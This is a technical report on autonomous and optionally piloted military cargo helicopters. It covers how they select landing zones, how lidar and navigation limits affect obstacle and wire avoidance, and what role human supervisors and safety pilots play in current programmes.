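# Autonomous cargo aircraft that choose their own landing zones: reliability and human oversight

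## What these aircraft are and which ones are flying

An optionally piloted aircraft can be flown by a pilot aboard, a remote crew or its own computers. Most of those now in development for cargo are existing helicopter models fitted with electronic flight controls, sensors and planning software. The United States Army and Marine Corps pay for much of this work. They want to send ammunition, water and medical supplies to small units that have no runway or helipad and perhaps nobody trained to guide a helicopter down.

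Flying the route is the older and easier part of that job. The helicopter then has to come down in a landing zone, an unprepared area that is usually a field or clearing. In a crewed helicopter, the pilots judge largely by eye whether the ground is safe. The newest optionally piloted aircraft do some of this with sensors and software.

### From request to unloading

In the Marine Corps designs, people decide whether a delivery is worth a flight, such as one taking ammunition and water to a platoon forty miles from its base, though they may enter that decision on a tablet. The operator of the R66 Turbinetruck, a cargo helicopter that Sikorsky and Robinson are developing for the Marines, types in the mission's objectives and the software then draws up a flight plan, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and Robinson Unmanned Secure U.S. Marine Corps Contract* (2026).

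Before carrying a load, the crew of an ordinary helicopter checks the aircraft's weight and balance, the fuel for the round trip, and the forecast, and the captain can refuse the flight. When there is no crew, people on the ground or the planning software must make those checks against the operating limits, which are the conditions of terrain, weather, light, speed and load for which an authority has approved the system. Daigle (2026) reported in *Uncrewed logistics aircraft avionics wins NAVAIR contract* that Near Earth Autonomy, a Pittsburgh company that builds autonomy systems for aircraft, is designing its own Marine Corps helicopter to work with the pallet jacks, forklifts and command networks that Marines already use.

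In flight, a crew looks out for wires, masts, trees and other aircraft, talks to air traffic control, and changes the route to avoid bad weather or newly closed airspace. An optionally piloted aircraft does part of the looking with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A remote supervisor, who monitors one or more aircraft from the ground and can redirect them or stop a landing, may talk to air traffic control. In tests, a safety pilot, who is aboard during autonomous flight to take over if needed, often does this instead. Two safety pilots talked to air traffic control during a November 2026 exercise with one converted Black Hawk, according to AIN's *Near Earth Autonomy’s RUC-60 Black Hawk Avoids Obstacles in Autonomous Test* (2026). If the data connection between the aircraft and its remote crew fails, which is called lost link, nobody on the ground can help.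 The aircraft then has to continue, turn back or land by rules that people wrote before departure.

The work gets harder near the platoon. FlightGlobal noted that troops communicate with helicopter crews by radio, coloured smoke, infrared strobes and hand signals, and that the crew combines these signals to understand a confused scene and land where the troops need the aircraft. To replace the crew, an autonomous helicopter would also have to respond to signals such as a soldier waving it away. Lyle Chamberlain, Near Earth's chief technology officer, told the outlet that removing the pilot means re-evaluating the whole operation, because crews have responsibilities that people take for granted.

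The crew then checks the slope and surface of the landing zone and looks for poles and wires around the edge, loose objects that the downwash could throw, and people. It picks a touchdown point, which is the exact position and heading at which the aircraft sets down, and a direction of approach that suits the wind. It also keeps in mind an abort path, an obstacle-free route for breaking off the approach. After touchdown, somebody has to decide whether the rotor should keep turning, when the platoon may walk up and unload, and when everyone is far enough away for take-off.

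### Approach, check and search

In news reports, "autonomous landing" can mean any of three abilities, which differ in how much of the site selection the software does. In an automatic approach, a person chooses the landing point and the software flies the helicopter to it. In a site check, a person proposes the point, and the software uses sensors to measure the ground there and can reject it. In an unaided search, a person specifies at most a general area, and the software finds both the landing zone and the touchdown point.

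Boeing's Approach-to-X (A2X) software flies automatic approaches in the CH-47 Chinook, the Army's big twin-rotor transport. The pilot sets the landing zone, final altitude, approach angle and speed at the start of the approach (Sampson, 2026, *Boeing lands Chinook without a pilot at the controls*). The software then steers the helicopter to that point, and the pilot can adjust the approach on the way down if something changes. By April 2026 Boeing had used A2X for more than 150 approaches, which ended anywhere between a 100-foot hover and the ground. The average error in final position was under five feet.

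Those figures come from the company and measure control, as the distance between where the pilot told the helicopter to go and where it ended up. A Chinook that landed exactly where it was told would score well even if the pilot had overlooked a ditch there. The average also doesn't show how large the worst error was, which matters more than the average when landing beside a line of trees.

Task & Purpose's *Army Chinook makes first landing without a pilot* describes what Boeing called the "first fully automated approach and landing". A pilot, in the helicopter or on the ground, still sets the location, speed and approach, although the article's title suggests an empty cockpit. Boeing's human factors lead for the Chinook said the aim was to lower the pilots' workload so that they can spend more time looking outside. The design therefore relies on a crew to judge the landing zone.

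A site check can judge an unsafe landing zone to be safe (false acceptance) or a safe one to be unsafe (false rejection). An unaided search can make the same errors over a much larger area. Because the software compares many candidates, it may choose the worst one if a single serious error makes that site look like the best.

Published accounts do not always make it easy to tell a site check from an unaided search. Jamison reported in *Airbus, Shield AI, L3Harris, Parry Labs Complete Autonomous H145 Test* that an Airbus H145 helicopter assessed its landing zone in spring 2026 tests, detected obstructions and redirected to alternate sites. The software was running one site check after another if the test team had loaded those alternates beforehand, but the flight came close to an unaided search if the helicopter found them with its own sensors. Jamison does not say which happened, so it is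 safer to treat the test as a site check.

### The Little Bird, the K-MAX and AACUS

None of this is new in principle. Boeing built the Unmanned Little Bird from a small civilian helicopter, the MD 530F, and first flew it autonomously in October 2004, with a safety pilot aboard. After about 450 flight hours, it made its first flight with nobody aboard in June 2006, following a programmed 20-minute circuit of the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. In 2010 it used lidar to avoid obstacles. Researchers also used it for landings at unprepared sites. They published that work in 2012, and the section on choosing a landing zone discusses it.

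The unmanned K-MAX is the only aircraft of this kind with a long record of real deliveries. Kaman designed the K-MAX to lift up to 6,000 pounds on a hook beneath the fuselage, then worked with Lockheed Martin to adapt it to fly without a pilot. The US Navy ordered two for the Marines in December 2010. On 17 December 2011, one of them brought about 3,500 pounds of food and supplies to Combat Outpost Payne in Afghanistan, the first cargo delivery by an unmanned aircraft in a combat zone. The deployment was planned for six months but lasted until May 2014, despite a crash in June 2013, and the two helicopters moved about 2,250 tons of cargo.

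Conditions favoured these helicopters, which flew mostly at night and at high altitude against an enemy that could not jam their signals. They also carried the cargo on a line to a point that planners had fixed in advance. This kind of approach is automatic, and the helicopter does not have to land to deliver cargo by hook.

The US Navy research office's Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS) was a package of sensors and software for landing at unprepared sites. Avionics Today (2014) reported on two test flights. A Marine used a handheld device to request resupply, and a K-MAX with Lockheed Martin's version of the system planned its route, approached and landed without input from anyone aboard. Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then Chief of Naval Research, described a helicopter that would find the best route and the best landing site near the troops, "all with the single touch of a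 handheld tablet".

Klunder was describing an unaided search. In that spring's demonstrations at Quantico, Virginia, with both a K-MAX and a Little Bird, the person with the tablet chose the landing point, so the demonstrations were closer to a site check. Klunder also thought the system could be ready for operational use within a year or two. Twelve years later, the Marine Corps is still testing prototypes, which is a reason for caution about the dates companies now give.

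### The programmes in late 2026

The Army is paying for two conversions of the UH-60 Black Hawk, its standard utility helicopter. Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin company that makes the Black Hawk, delivered one of them, the H-60Mx, in March 2026. It has electronic "fly-by-wire" controls instead of mechanical ones and runs Sikorsky's MATRIX autonomy software, which grew out of a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make a removable automation kit for existing aircraft. Army pilots and engineers will test how well people can control the helicopter from the ground and how it performs on its own in realistic missions, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Takes Major Leap into Future of Aviation* (2026), a release on the US military's media service.

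The larger aim is the Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler (SAFE), a kit that the Army would like to install across its hundreds of Black Hawks and build into later aircraft. The H-60Mx is the main testbed. Taylor (2026), in *Autonomy suite integrated on UH-60MX Black Hawk helicopter for U.S. Army*, reports that Sikorsky has put its MATRIX kit on the A, L and M models of the Black Hawk, so the idea of one kit for a mixed fleet has some practical support.

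An older Sikorsky demonstrator flew for 30 minutes with nobody aboard in 2022, Military Times reported. That October it carried 500 pounds of real and simulated blood (400 units) over 83 miles, and on another mission it flew at 100 knots with a 2,600-pound external load, according to *Uncrewed Black Hawk helicopter flies in U.S. Army test* (Taylor, 2022). In a 2025 exercise, a National Guard soldier who was not an aviator directed it from a tablet while it carried a 2,900-pound water trailer on a sling, according to AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk*. None of these reports mentions sensors judging the ground before a landing, so on this evidence Sikorsky has shown automatic flight only to places that people chose.

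Near Earth's conversion, the RUC-60, uses the older UH-60L. The Army will retire more than 700 UH-60Ls in the next few years. It awarded Near Earth $15 million in April 2025, and the company's partners are Honeywell, Moog and XP Services. One of Near Earth's Black Hawks flew automatically from take-off to landing that July. In 2026 the RUC-60 landed at unprepared sites, and in the November exercise, which Near Earth ran independently of the Army, the aircraft evaluated such sites for slopes and other hazards, according to AVweb's *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*. That counts as a site check, though AVweb did not say how many sites the software accepted or refused. Near Earth told AIN that it expects to fly with no pilot aboard in late 2027 or 2028.

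The Marine Corps has two programmes for aircraft of roughly similar size that differ mainly in who would own them. The Aerial Logistics Connector (ALC) would belong to the aviation side of the Corps and support a whole task force. The Medium Aerial Resupply Vehicle – Expeditionary Logistics (MARV-EL) would belong to the ground units that need the supplies. According to Military Times, Lieutenant Colonel Ben Link, who heads work on vertical take-off concepts at a Marine aviation innovation unit, described this difference to an audience in Washington in spring 2026 and said the Corps was still closely examining where the system should go.

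For ALC, Airbus is converting the UH-72 Lakota, a military relative of the H145, into the MQ-72C. Shield AI supplies the autonomy software, L3Harris supplies the architecture that connects the parts, and Parry Labs supplies the computing. Airbus won its first award in April 2024 and finished a seventh round of flight tests in September 2026, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). In early October, Airbus showed the aircraft to the Army in Huntsville, Alabama, according to Defense Daily's *Airbus Demos Unmanned Lakota For Army, Details Latest Flight Tests*. TechRadar's *Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away* reports that a safety pilot was aboard and a human operator had supplied the flight plan. Airbus doesn't expect to add the nose doors that would speed up loading until about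 2029 or 2030.

The other ALC aircraft is a Leonardo AW139, a medium twin-engine helicopter that Near Earth is modifying with Honeywell. It made an autonomous test flight in 2025. Sikorsky also took part in the first phase of ALC that year.

Two earlier contestants for MARV-EL failed to meet the Marine Corps' requirements in a flight test at Yuma, and the Navy reopened the competition in July 2024, according to McDonald in *USMC MARV-EL programme taps two companies for Increment 2*. In April 2026, the Navy announced the new winners, Near Earth with a Bell 505 and Sikorsky with Robinson's R66 Turbinetruck. Sikorsky's contract is worth $15.5 million, and budget documents suggest about $13.5 million for Near Earth. The aircraft must carry 1,300 to 2,500 pounds to a combat radius of 100 nautical miles.

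The Turbinetruck can only fly uncrewed, because Robinson replaces the whole cockpit with cargo doors. FlightGlobal's *Robinson reveals autonomous TurbineTruck variant of R66 amid wider uncrewed systems push* gives its useful load as 1,500 pounds, compared with 1,420 for the standard R66. Useful load normally includes fuel, so the aircraft would carry less cargo than that on a 100-mile delivery. The cargo weight might be close to the bottom of the required range unless Robinson reduces the empty weight further, which its chief executive expects it to do.

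| Aircraft and programme | Who builds it | What it carries | Pilot aboard in tests? | Landing ability shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-60Mx (Army, testbed for SAFE) | Sikorsky, with the Army and DARPA | Black Hawk cargo; the older demonstrator carried 2,900 lb on a sling | Can fly with or without; the older demonstrator flew empty in 2022 | Automatic approach, on the older demonstrator |
| RUC-60 (Army contract) | Near Earth, Honeywell, Moog, XP Services | Up to 8,000 lb, as a goal | Two safety pilots | Site check |
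| MQ-72C (Marine Corps ALC) | Airbus, Shield AI, L3Harris, Parry Labs | Supplies in the cabin | Safety pilot | Site check with diversion to alternates, on the related H145 |
| AW139 (Marine Corps ALC) | Near Earth and Honeywell, on a Leonardo airframe | Supplies for dispersed units | Not stated for the 2025 flight | Autonomous flight in 2025; no landing detail |
| Bell 505 (Marine Corps MARV-EL) | Near Earth, Bell, Moog, XP Services | 1,300–2,500 lb required | Integration and tests run for 36 months from April 2026 | None yet |
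| R66 Turbinetruck (Marine Corps MARV-EL) | Sikorsky and Robinson | 1,500 lb useful load, probably including fuel | No cockpit; first flight planned for 2027 | None yet |

The last column lists no unaided search for a landing zone. A company may have flown one without announcing it, but these firms readily publicise successes like this.

The Marine Corps describes these aircraft more cautiously than the press does. It wants to try at least one ALC helicopter from each of the two vendors with one of its regiments in the Pacific in 2027. "Very likely, they will not be completely autonomous aircraft," Link said. They will be optionally piloted, and the Corps hopes to reach full autonomy by the end of a five-year programme that was then two years old, or about 2029. The Marines who use the prototypes are supposed to help decide what the final aircraft must do.

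Regulations are part of the reason test aircraft carry pilots. Boeing flew the Little Bird without human input near Manassas, Virginia, in 2013, but kept a pilot aboard to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration. In Europe, Airbus first flew its U145, a cargo version of the H145 for civil and military customers, in November 2026 with a pilot and a flight test engineer aboard. Airbus told reporters that carrying a crew let it test the technology without the strict rules for purely uncrewed aircraft, according to AIN's *Airbus Starts Flight Campaign With Autonomous H145 Helicopter* (2026). The finished U145 will have no cockpit, and Airbus expects it to enter service at the beginning of the next decade. The presence of a crew in a test aircraft is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the software, though it does mean somebody was there to catch a mistake.

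### Why operators want the crew out, and who remains at risk

Military officials most often cite danger to crews as the reason for wanting these aircraft. Avionics Today reported that the Navy's research office traced the need to Iraq and Afghanistan, where supply crews came under fire. Planners now worry about opponents with large numbers of precision-guided weapons. As FlightGlobal described the argument, a commander could use an optionally piloted helicopter to send supplies or collect casualties in conditions too dangerous for a crewed flight.

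Some of the other reasons would hold in peacetime. Crews are scarce and have to sleep, which Daigle lists among the company's arguments for the uncrewed Bell 505. Conversion also keeps old airframes flying. Near Earth's chief executive claims that each retiring Black Hawk could move up to 90,000 pounds of cargo a day, a figure that presumably assumes short trips and quick loading. Meanwhile, the Army plans to cut more than 6,000 aviation posts. AVweb presented those cuts and the growth of autonomous aviation as parts of one restructuring, but neither it nor Task & Purpose reports that the Army expects these helicopters to do the work of the people who leave.

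Removing the crew protects the people most certain to be hurt in a bad landing, but the platoon on the ground is still at risk. Its members wait beside the landing zone, quite possibly in the dark, and then walk up to the helicopter to unload it. If the software accepts ground that is too steep, or misses a stump or a wire, the helicopter can roll over, and a rotor that strikes the ground throws pieces of blade a long way. The wreck may contain fuel and ammunition. It may also block the only usable landing zone for the next helicopter, which could be coming for the wounded.

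Some flights without a crew will still carry people. The 2022 tests of Sikorsky's demonstrator included casualty evacuation, and a patient on a stretcher can't take the controls or judge whether the ground below looks safe. Safety pilots are also at risk during testing, and pilots of nearby aircraft depend on the helicopter keeping to its route. If the helicopter wrongly rejects a safe landing zone and turns back, the platoon expecting the delivery goes without ammunition and water, or waits for a truck or crewed helicopter, whose crew must then travel the route that the uncrewed one was meant to spare them.

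## How the aircraft finds its position and avoids obstacles

A helicopter flying to a platoon without a pilot's help must continually determine its position, detect obstacles and choose a path. Lidar, cameras or radar measure the surroundings, while satellite and inertial instruments measure the helicopter's position and attitude (where it points and how far it tilts). Software combines these measurements into a map, plans a path through the empty space and sends it to the autopilot, which moves the controls. An error in one step carries into the next, so if the lidar misses a wire, the autopilot can follow the planned path exactly and still hit the wire.

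### What lidar, cameras and radar miss

Scherer, Chamberlain and Singh (2012), in *Autonomous landing at unprepared sites by a full-scale helicopter*, described the sensor that guided Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird. They chose lidar because they needed fine detail from a moving helicopter. A radar that could distinguish small objects would have needed a large antenna, and cameras measured depth too coarsely except at close range. Their lidar fired about 85,000 pulses a second, had a range of 150 m and measured distance to within centimetres. It swept a 100-degree arc from side to side 100 times a second. It faced forward to look for obstacles, nodding up and down about once a second. It pointed straight down to survey the ground, and the helicopter's movement placed each sweep further along.

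Newer aircraft combine sensors. TechRadar reported that Airbus's MQ-72C has one lidar facing forward, another facing backward and a camera in the nose. A camera adds colour and texture, which can help the aircraft tell surfaces apart, but it needs light and contrast.

Dust is a particular problem for helicopters because they stir it up. *Self-Aware Helicopters* (Chamberlain, Scherer and Singh, 2011) points out that a system that has to hover close to the ground to measure it can raise a dust storm that blocks the view, which pilots call brownout. Laser light also bounces off dust, raindrops and snowflakes. The Little Bird's lidar could record several echoes from one pulse, so it might still detect a later echo from the ground through thin dust or leaves, but not through a thick cloud. Radar waves are much longer than light waves and pass more easily through dust and most rain, so radar can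 still be useful in brownout even though its image is coarse.

Water causes two problems for lidar. The Little Bird's lidar sometimes registered water as a smooth, level surface, which looks like an excellent landing site on a map. At other times it got no return, and the software rejected the area for lack of data. In *Hierarchal Planning Demonstrated in Autonomous Flight*, Goerzen, Takahashi and colleagues at the US Army report that they also got few or no returns from water when they flew a Black Hawk in Virginia in July 2023. Before their helicopter crosses water more than about a kilometre wide, they enter an artificial floor in the software so that the aircraft stays above it.

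The same team sorted lidar errors into four types for its flight simulator:

- random errors in distance, of around 10 cm
- missing returns, which become common near the sensor's maximum range
- false returns, where the sensor reports an object that isn't there
- slow drift in the estimate of where the sensor is and where it points

The team measured each type in flight, for example by scanning a runway from a hover and checking how far the points scattered from a flat plane. The simulator still treated water as land. When the team compared a simulated flight with the real one in Virginia, the simulated helicopter flew higher because it kept its distance from water that the real lidar barely detected. Simulation results therefore need checking over each kind of surface, even after careful calibration.

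### Putting every measurement on one map

A lidar return gives the distance and direction from the sensor to a point. To place that point on a map, the software needs the sensor's position and orientation at the instant of the pulse. Satellite navigation gives the position. Between satellite fixes, an inertial unit tracks movement with accelerometers and with gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A standard method called a Kalman filter combines the satellite and inertial measurements, weighting each by how much error it is likely to contain.

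A small error in direction shifts a point sideways by roughly the range multiplied by the error in radians, so the shift grows with distance. At 100 m, an error of 0.01 degrees moves a point by less than 2 cm. An error of 0.1 degrees moves it by 17 cm, which is more than the height of the smallest obstacle that Scherer and colleagues set out to detect, a 15 cm railway rail. Timing errors have similar effects. If the nose is pitching at 10 degrees a second and the lidar's clock is off by a hundredth of a second, the direction is off by 0.1 degrees.

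When thousands of points each shift by a different amount, the map blurs, so flat ground looks rough and a low obstacle can disappear into the roughness. The Little Bird team limited this by bolting the lidar rigidly to the inertial unit, synchronising their clocks and using differential GPS, in which a receiver at a known point on the ground supplies corrections. The reported position accuracy was 1 cm. An Army helicopter flying forty miles to a platoon may not have such a receiver nearby.

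Even this equipment could not position points accurately enough to judge a landing zone during the approach, partly because of the angle of view. On a shallow approach, a small error in the lidar's aim becomes almost entirely an error in a point's height, so level ground can seem to have a step in it. When the lidar is aimed straight down, the same error moves the point sideways and hardly changes its height, so the Little Bird flew over the area first and mapped it from above.

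An error that shifts the whole map equally is less harmful while the helicopter uses only that map. Chamberlain and colleagues found that maps made without differential GPS were consistent within a single pass but might not match maps made later. A helicopter that measures an obstacle and avoids it within seconds can tolerate this. The risk is greater if the helicopter must reach coordinates supplied by someone else, because a ten-foot error can land it on a boulder beside the intended spot.

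### How small an obstacle can slip between scan lines

A lidar map has gaps even if every point in it is positioned perfectly. The helicopter moves forward between sweeps, so when the lidar points straight down, the distance between scan lines is the helicopter's speed divided by the scan rate. The Little Bird surveyed landing zones at 40 knots (20.6 m/s) with 100 sweeps a second, so its scan lines were about 21 cm apart.

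Scherer and colleagues wanted to detect obstacles of 15 cm. Their formula for the highest safe survey speed multiplies the obstacle size by the scan rate, which gives 0.15 m × 100 per second, or 15 m/s (29 knots), but they report 20 m/s (39 knots). They may have used 20 cm by mistake, since that would give 20 m/s and they use a spacing of about 20 cm between points elsewhere in the paper. They also report a maximum survey height of 58 m, although the printed formula gives roughly 40 m. The helicopter made its surveys at 150 feet (46 m), so by the formulas it flew both too fast and too high for a 15 cm obstacle.

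In the same flights, the lidar did pick out pallets only four inches high, because a pallet is about a metre long and several scan lines cross it. A narrow stump or an upright stake is harder to detect. An object that measures 15 cm along the direction of flight would fall between lines 21 cm apart roughly one time in four. Flying more slowly or making a second pass, whose lines would probably land in different places, would reduce the chance of missing it. But both would keep the helicopter above the landing zone for longer, which soldiers under fire may not want.

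### From the map to the autopilot

The Little Bird used an evidence grid to find obstacles in the air. The grid divides the surrounding space into small cells and estimates how likely each one is to be occupied. Laser returns from a cell raise the estimate, and pulses that pass through lower it, so a single false return has little effect. But a thin object may send back only an occasional pulse, which can look like noise.

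The software next enlarges every obstacle by the size of the helicopter plus a safety margin. It can then treat the helicopter as a single point and look for a path that stays outside the enlarged obstacles. If the current path crosses one, the software plans a new path.

Goerzen and colleagues divided the planning on their Black Hawk into three levels. The top level plans about half an hour of flight using a stored terrain map. It gives each 100 m square a risk based on the time needed to cross it, the height of the terrain and any threats an operator has marked, then searches for the route with the lowest total. It combines two risks A and B as A + B − AB, the probability that at least one of two independent events will happen, so risks of 0.10 and 0.20 combine to 0.28. The dangers may not be independent, since an enemy may well put a missile launcher on the highest ridge, but the team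 says it could adapt the calculation.

The middle level plans about three minutes ahead using the latest lidar measurements. It makes a complete new plan every two seconds and sends a velocity command every second. It also has final control over distance from the terrain, so the helicopter should stay clear even if the top level puts a waypoint inside a hill. The lowest level covers about the next 30 seconds and turns the velocity commands into control movements.

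The levels did not work well together at first, because the top level specified an altitude for every waypoint. If a waypoint fell in a narrow valley, the helicopter sometimes slowed and descended into it when it could have flown straight across. Over steep ground, the coarse map could put a waypoint too close to the slope. The middle level then searched for a way to reach it and sometimes found none, so the helicopter hovered and sent the operator an error message. The team solved this by removing the altitude from every waypoint except the last.

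In 21 simulated missions, adding the top level reduced the helicopter's height above the ground by 9 percent and made the missions 10 percent longer, with no significant change in clearance over ridges. The team then flew the system for 97 minutes around Virginia's Shenandoah Valley with an evaluation pilot aboard. Because of a wrong setting, the top level tried to avoid changes in altitude and sometimes headed for high ground, the opposite of what the team wanted. This mistake, which better sensors would not have prevented, shows why the level that avoids terrain shouldn't depend on the one that draws the route.

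The last step is the link to the autopilot. On the Little Bird, this link accepted only a list of waypoints, so the software could not steer the helicopter along a smooth curve. It had to choose a few points and simulate how the autopilot would fly between them.

Chamberlain and colleagues tested obstacle avoidance by extending a 20 m crane into the helicopter's path without putting it on the map. A test pilot was aboard. In the first three of five runs, the helicopter approached about 5 m above the top of the crane, so that it would pass overhead if the software did nothing. In the last two, it approached just below the top at 21 knots. It went around the crane every time, with at least 35 m between the crane and the rotor. A single crane in open air leaves plenty of room for such a wide margin. The researchers said that weaving through more cluttered airspace would need a closer link between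 the planner and the autopilot.

Newer conversions give the software more direct control. The RUC-60, Near Earth Autonomy's converted Black Hawk, has a four-axis Moog autopilot that can fly the helicopter without a pilot touching the stick, according to FlightGlobal's *Near Earth Autonomy plans additional test flights of UH-60L autonomous demonstrator*.

### Stopping, turning and climbing

The faster a helicopter flies, the farther ahead its lidar has to detect obstacles. The distance the helicopter needs to stop is d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake and a is its braking rate. The term vt is the distance it covers while the software detects the obstacle and makes a new plan. The term v²/(2a) is the braking distance, which quadruples when the speed doubles.

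The table assumes a delay of 1 second and braking at 2 m/s². Both values are illustrative and were not measured on any of these aircraft. The third column gives the spacing between scan lines for a lidar that points down and sweeps 100 times a second.

| Speed | Where it comes from | Space between scan lines | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 knots | Little Bird's fastest runs at the crane | 11 cm | 40 m |
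| 40 knots | Little Bird's landing zone surveys | 21 cm | 126 m |
| 80 knots | Army Black Hawk's standard terrain mode | 41 cm | 465 m |
| 100 knots | Army Black Hawk's fast terrain mode | 51 cm | 713 m |

The Little Bird's lidar has a range of 150 m, which would let the helicopter stop from about 44 knots. This fits the team's own simulations, in which the helicopter avoided the crane at up to 40 knots. To stop from 100 knots, it would need almost five times the lidar's range.

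A helicopter can sometimes turn to avoid an obstacle instead of stopping. At high speed, turning takes less room than stopping because the distance needed grows roughly in proportion to speed, not with its square. With the same 1-second delay, a helicopter flying at 100 knots and banked at 30 degrees travels about 215 m forward while moving 30 m to one side. At 10 degrees of bank, it needs about 350 m. These figures leave out the time needed to roll into the turn, so the real distances are longer.

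The smaller angle may be closer to what aircraft use in practice. Goerzen and colleagues report that the Army's Black Hawk had a limit of 30 degrees but reached only about 10 in tests where it turned around. The lidar's field of view was too narrow to cover where a tighter turn would take the helicopter. They expect pointing the sensor into the turn to help.

Turning also requires clear space to turn into. If a row of trees or a power line stretches across the route, the helicopter has to climb or stop. At 100 knots it can gain height by giving up some speed, but at low speed it depends more on spare engine power, which heavy cargo, hot weather and high ground all reduce. The lidar also has to detect the top of the obstacle early enough for the software to calculate how far to climb.

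Current lidars reach farther than the Little Bird's did, but the companies have published few figures. AVweb reported that the RUC-60's long-range lidar detected obstacles at greater distances, but gave no figures. To fly at 100 knots close to obstacles, the RUC-60 would need to dependably detect even the hardest-to-detect obstacle from several hundred metres away.

### Wires

That obstacle is usually a wire. The Little Bird's laser beam spread to about 3 cm across at 100 m, so a cable 1 cm thick would reflect only part of each pulse that hit it, and many pulses would miss it altogether. In the forward position, the lidar made about 50 sweeps on each upward or downward nod. If the nod covered 30 degrees (an assumed figure), the sweeps would be about a metre apart at 100 m, and a level wire could lie between two of them. The lidar is more likely to detect the wire as the helicopter gets closer,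 but the helicopter then has less room to react.

Chamberlain and colleagues reported that their system could detect wires, chain-link fences and low pallets from up to 100 m away. Under the assumptions in the table, a helicopter flying at about 35 knots could stop within that distance. But 100 m is the maximum reported range, and a safe speed limit would have to be based on the distance at which the lidar almost always detects a wire, including thin or dark wires and wires that run nearly parallel to the flight path.

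Software can also look for poles and infer the wires between them, or use a stored map of power lines. Neither method helps much with a cable recently strung between two trees. Cameras have trouble detecting wires against a dark or cluttered background. Radar detects metal wires best when its beam hits them at close to a right angle, and may get only a weak echo from other angles.

Near the ground, Scherer and colleagues could not tell grass from steel wire in their lidar data, so their software treated both as rough terrain and rejected the spot. This was cautious, but it could keep a helicopter from landing in a safe meadow.

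Announcements from 2025 and 2026 contain little about wires. In November 2025, the Robinson Helicopter Company (2025) agreed with Lake Fusion Technologies, a German sensor company, to explore integrating and possibly selling a lidar system that warns of obstacles, but the companies did not announce a detection rate for wires. Warning a pilot is also easier than guiding an autonomous helicopter, because the pilot may still see a wire that the system misses.

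### The Army's RASCAL flights

The US Army tested obstacle avoidance over much longer distances with RASCAL, a JUH-60A Black Hawk that it used as a flying laboratory. It had programmable electronic controls and a lidar made by H.N. Burns, and it kept its standard mechanical and hydraulic controls as a backup.

On 5 November 2012, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flew autonomously for 23 miles over the Diablo Range in California, at an average of 40 knots and between 200 and 400 feet above the ground, according to the Army's own account (Brokke, 2012, *Army Black Hawk flies autonomously over California*). The software had no map of the terrain and planned the helicopter's path from lidar measurements. Two experimental test pilots, a system operator and a researcher were aboard. At the end of the run, the software found a landing spot in a forest clearing and guided the helicopter to a hover 60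 feet up, accurate to within a foot.

As with Boeing's Chinook approaches, that last figure measures control and says little about how good the chosen spot was.

Defense Daily reported that follow-up tests in the same hills added high-power lines, other aircraft and a box canyon, which is closed at one end, so the helicopter has to find its way back out. Pilots were again aboard to take over if necessary. The Army also supplied its software for choosing landing areas to industry, and an unmanned K-MAX used it in a demonstration in June 2013.

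Whalley, Takahashi and colleagues (2014) reported in *Autonomous Black Hawk in Flight* that RASCAL flew about 750 km autonomously over the whole programme, including 230 km at low altitude in mountains using the obstacle avoidance system. The software avoided obstacles, including wires, and selected landing sites in a range of places and conditions. The researchers also validated a complete approach, in which the helicopter cruised, descended to fly low over the terrain and went to a landing spot that the software picked along the way. This came closer to an unaided search for a landing zone than most of the publicised tests of 2026 did.

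At an average of 40 knots, 230 km takes only about three hours. That is good evidence that the method works in mountains, which are large and solid and reflect plenty of laser light. It is much weaker evidence that the method detects wires, because a helicopter may meet only a few in that distance and a single undetected wire could cause a crash.

Goerzen and colleagues wrote that an improved sensor later let RASCAL fly at up to 114 knots. *Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System* (2016) covers Army tests in which the pilot could redirect the helicopter at any time and choose among landing points that the software offered. By 2022 the Army had moved its software to a Black Hawk more like those in its fleet. This helicopter scanned the landing area, displayed candidate points, and hovered until the pilot picked one.

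### The RUC-60 and MQ-72C in autumn 2026

The RUC-60 combined several of these functions in Near Earth's exercise at Tullahoma, Tennessee, on 19 November 2026. It took off and landed by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet and changed course around obstacles. Operators on the ground ordered it to hold position when it was more than 45 nautical miles away. AIN described an image from the company's video in which lidar points mark a row of trees, a red line shows the path the trees block and a green line climbs over them.

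The account comes from the company, which announced the exercise four days later. Near Earth's chief strategy officer told AIN that the two safety pilots never had to intervene. That is encouraging, but its value depends on how difficult the flights were. AVweb's report does not give the helicopter's speed, the number of obstacles it met, how far away it detected them or how closely it passed them, and it doesn't mention wires. Terrain following at 300 feet keeps a helicopter above most trees and ordinary power lines, so avoiding obstacles is harder during the descent.

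During one of five demonstration flights at Huntsville Executive Airport in Alabama, the MQ-72C worked out a route around a restricted area that appeared after the flight began. TechRadar credits the US Army with the test, but Airbus conducted the flights, apparently as part of its October demonstration for the Army. Jaysen Yochim, who directs the programme at Airbus, said the pilot aboard never had to take over.

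A no-fly zone has no physical surface for the lidars to detect, and the helicopter receives its exact boundaries as coordinates. The test therefore exercised the planning software and the link to the autopilot but did not show whether the lidars could detect a mast or a wire. TechRadar does not report how long the software took to find the new route or how far it stayed from the boundary. Airbus and its partners had worked on obstacle detection separately, in test flights with the related H145, according to the company's press release, reproduced in Naval News' *Airbus and Lakota Connector Partners Successfully Execute Fourth Autonomous Flight Test*.

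### When satellite signals are missing or false

All of these systems work best with satellite navigation, which an enemy will try to disrupt. The satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach a helicopter, so a jammer can drown them out with noise on the same frequencies. A spoofer transmits imitation signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position.

When jamming blocks the signals, the aircraft can navigate with the inertial unit alone for a while, but the unit's errors grow quickly. The gyroscopes on the Little Bird drifted by less than 10 degrees an hour. If one drifted by the full 10 degrees an hour, the unit's estimate of which way is down would gradually tilt, and the unit would count a small part of gravity as forward or sideways acceleration. The resulting position error is about gωt³/6, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ω is the drift rate in radians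 per second and t is the time in seconds. This gives an error of about 17 m after one minute and 137 m after two. Better gyroscopes slow this growth considerably, but they cost more, and the error still increases until something corrects it.

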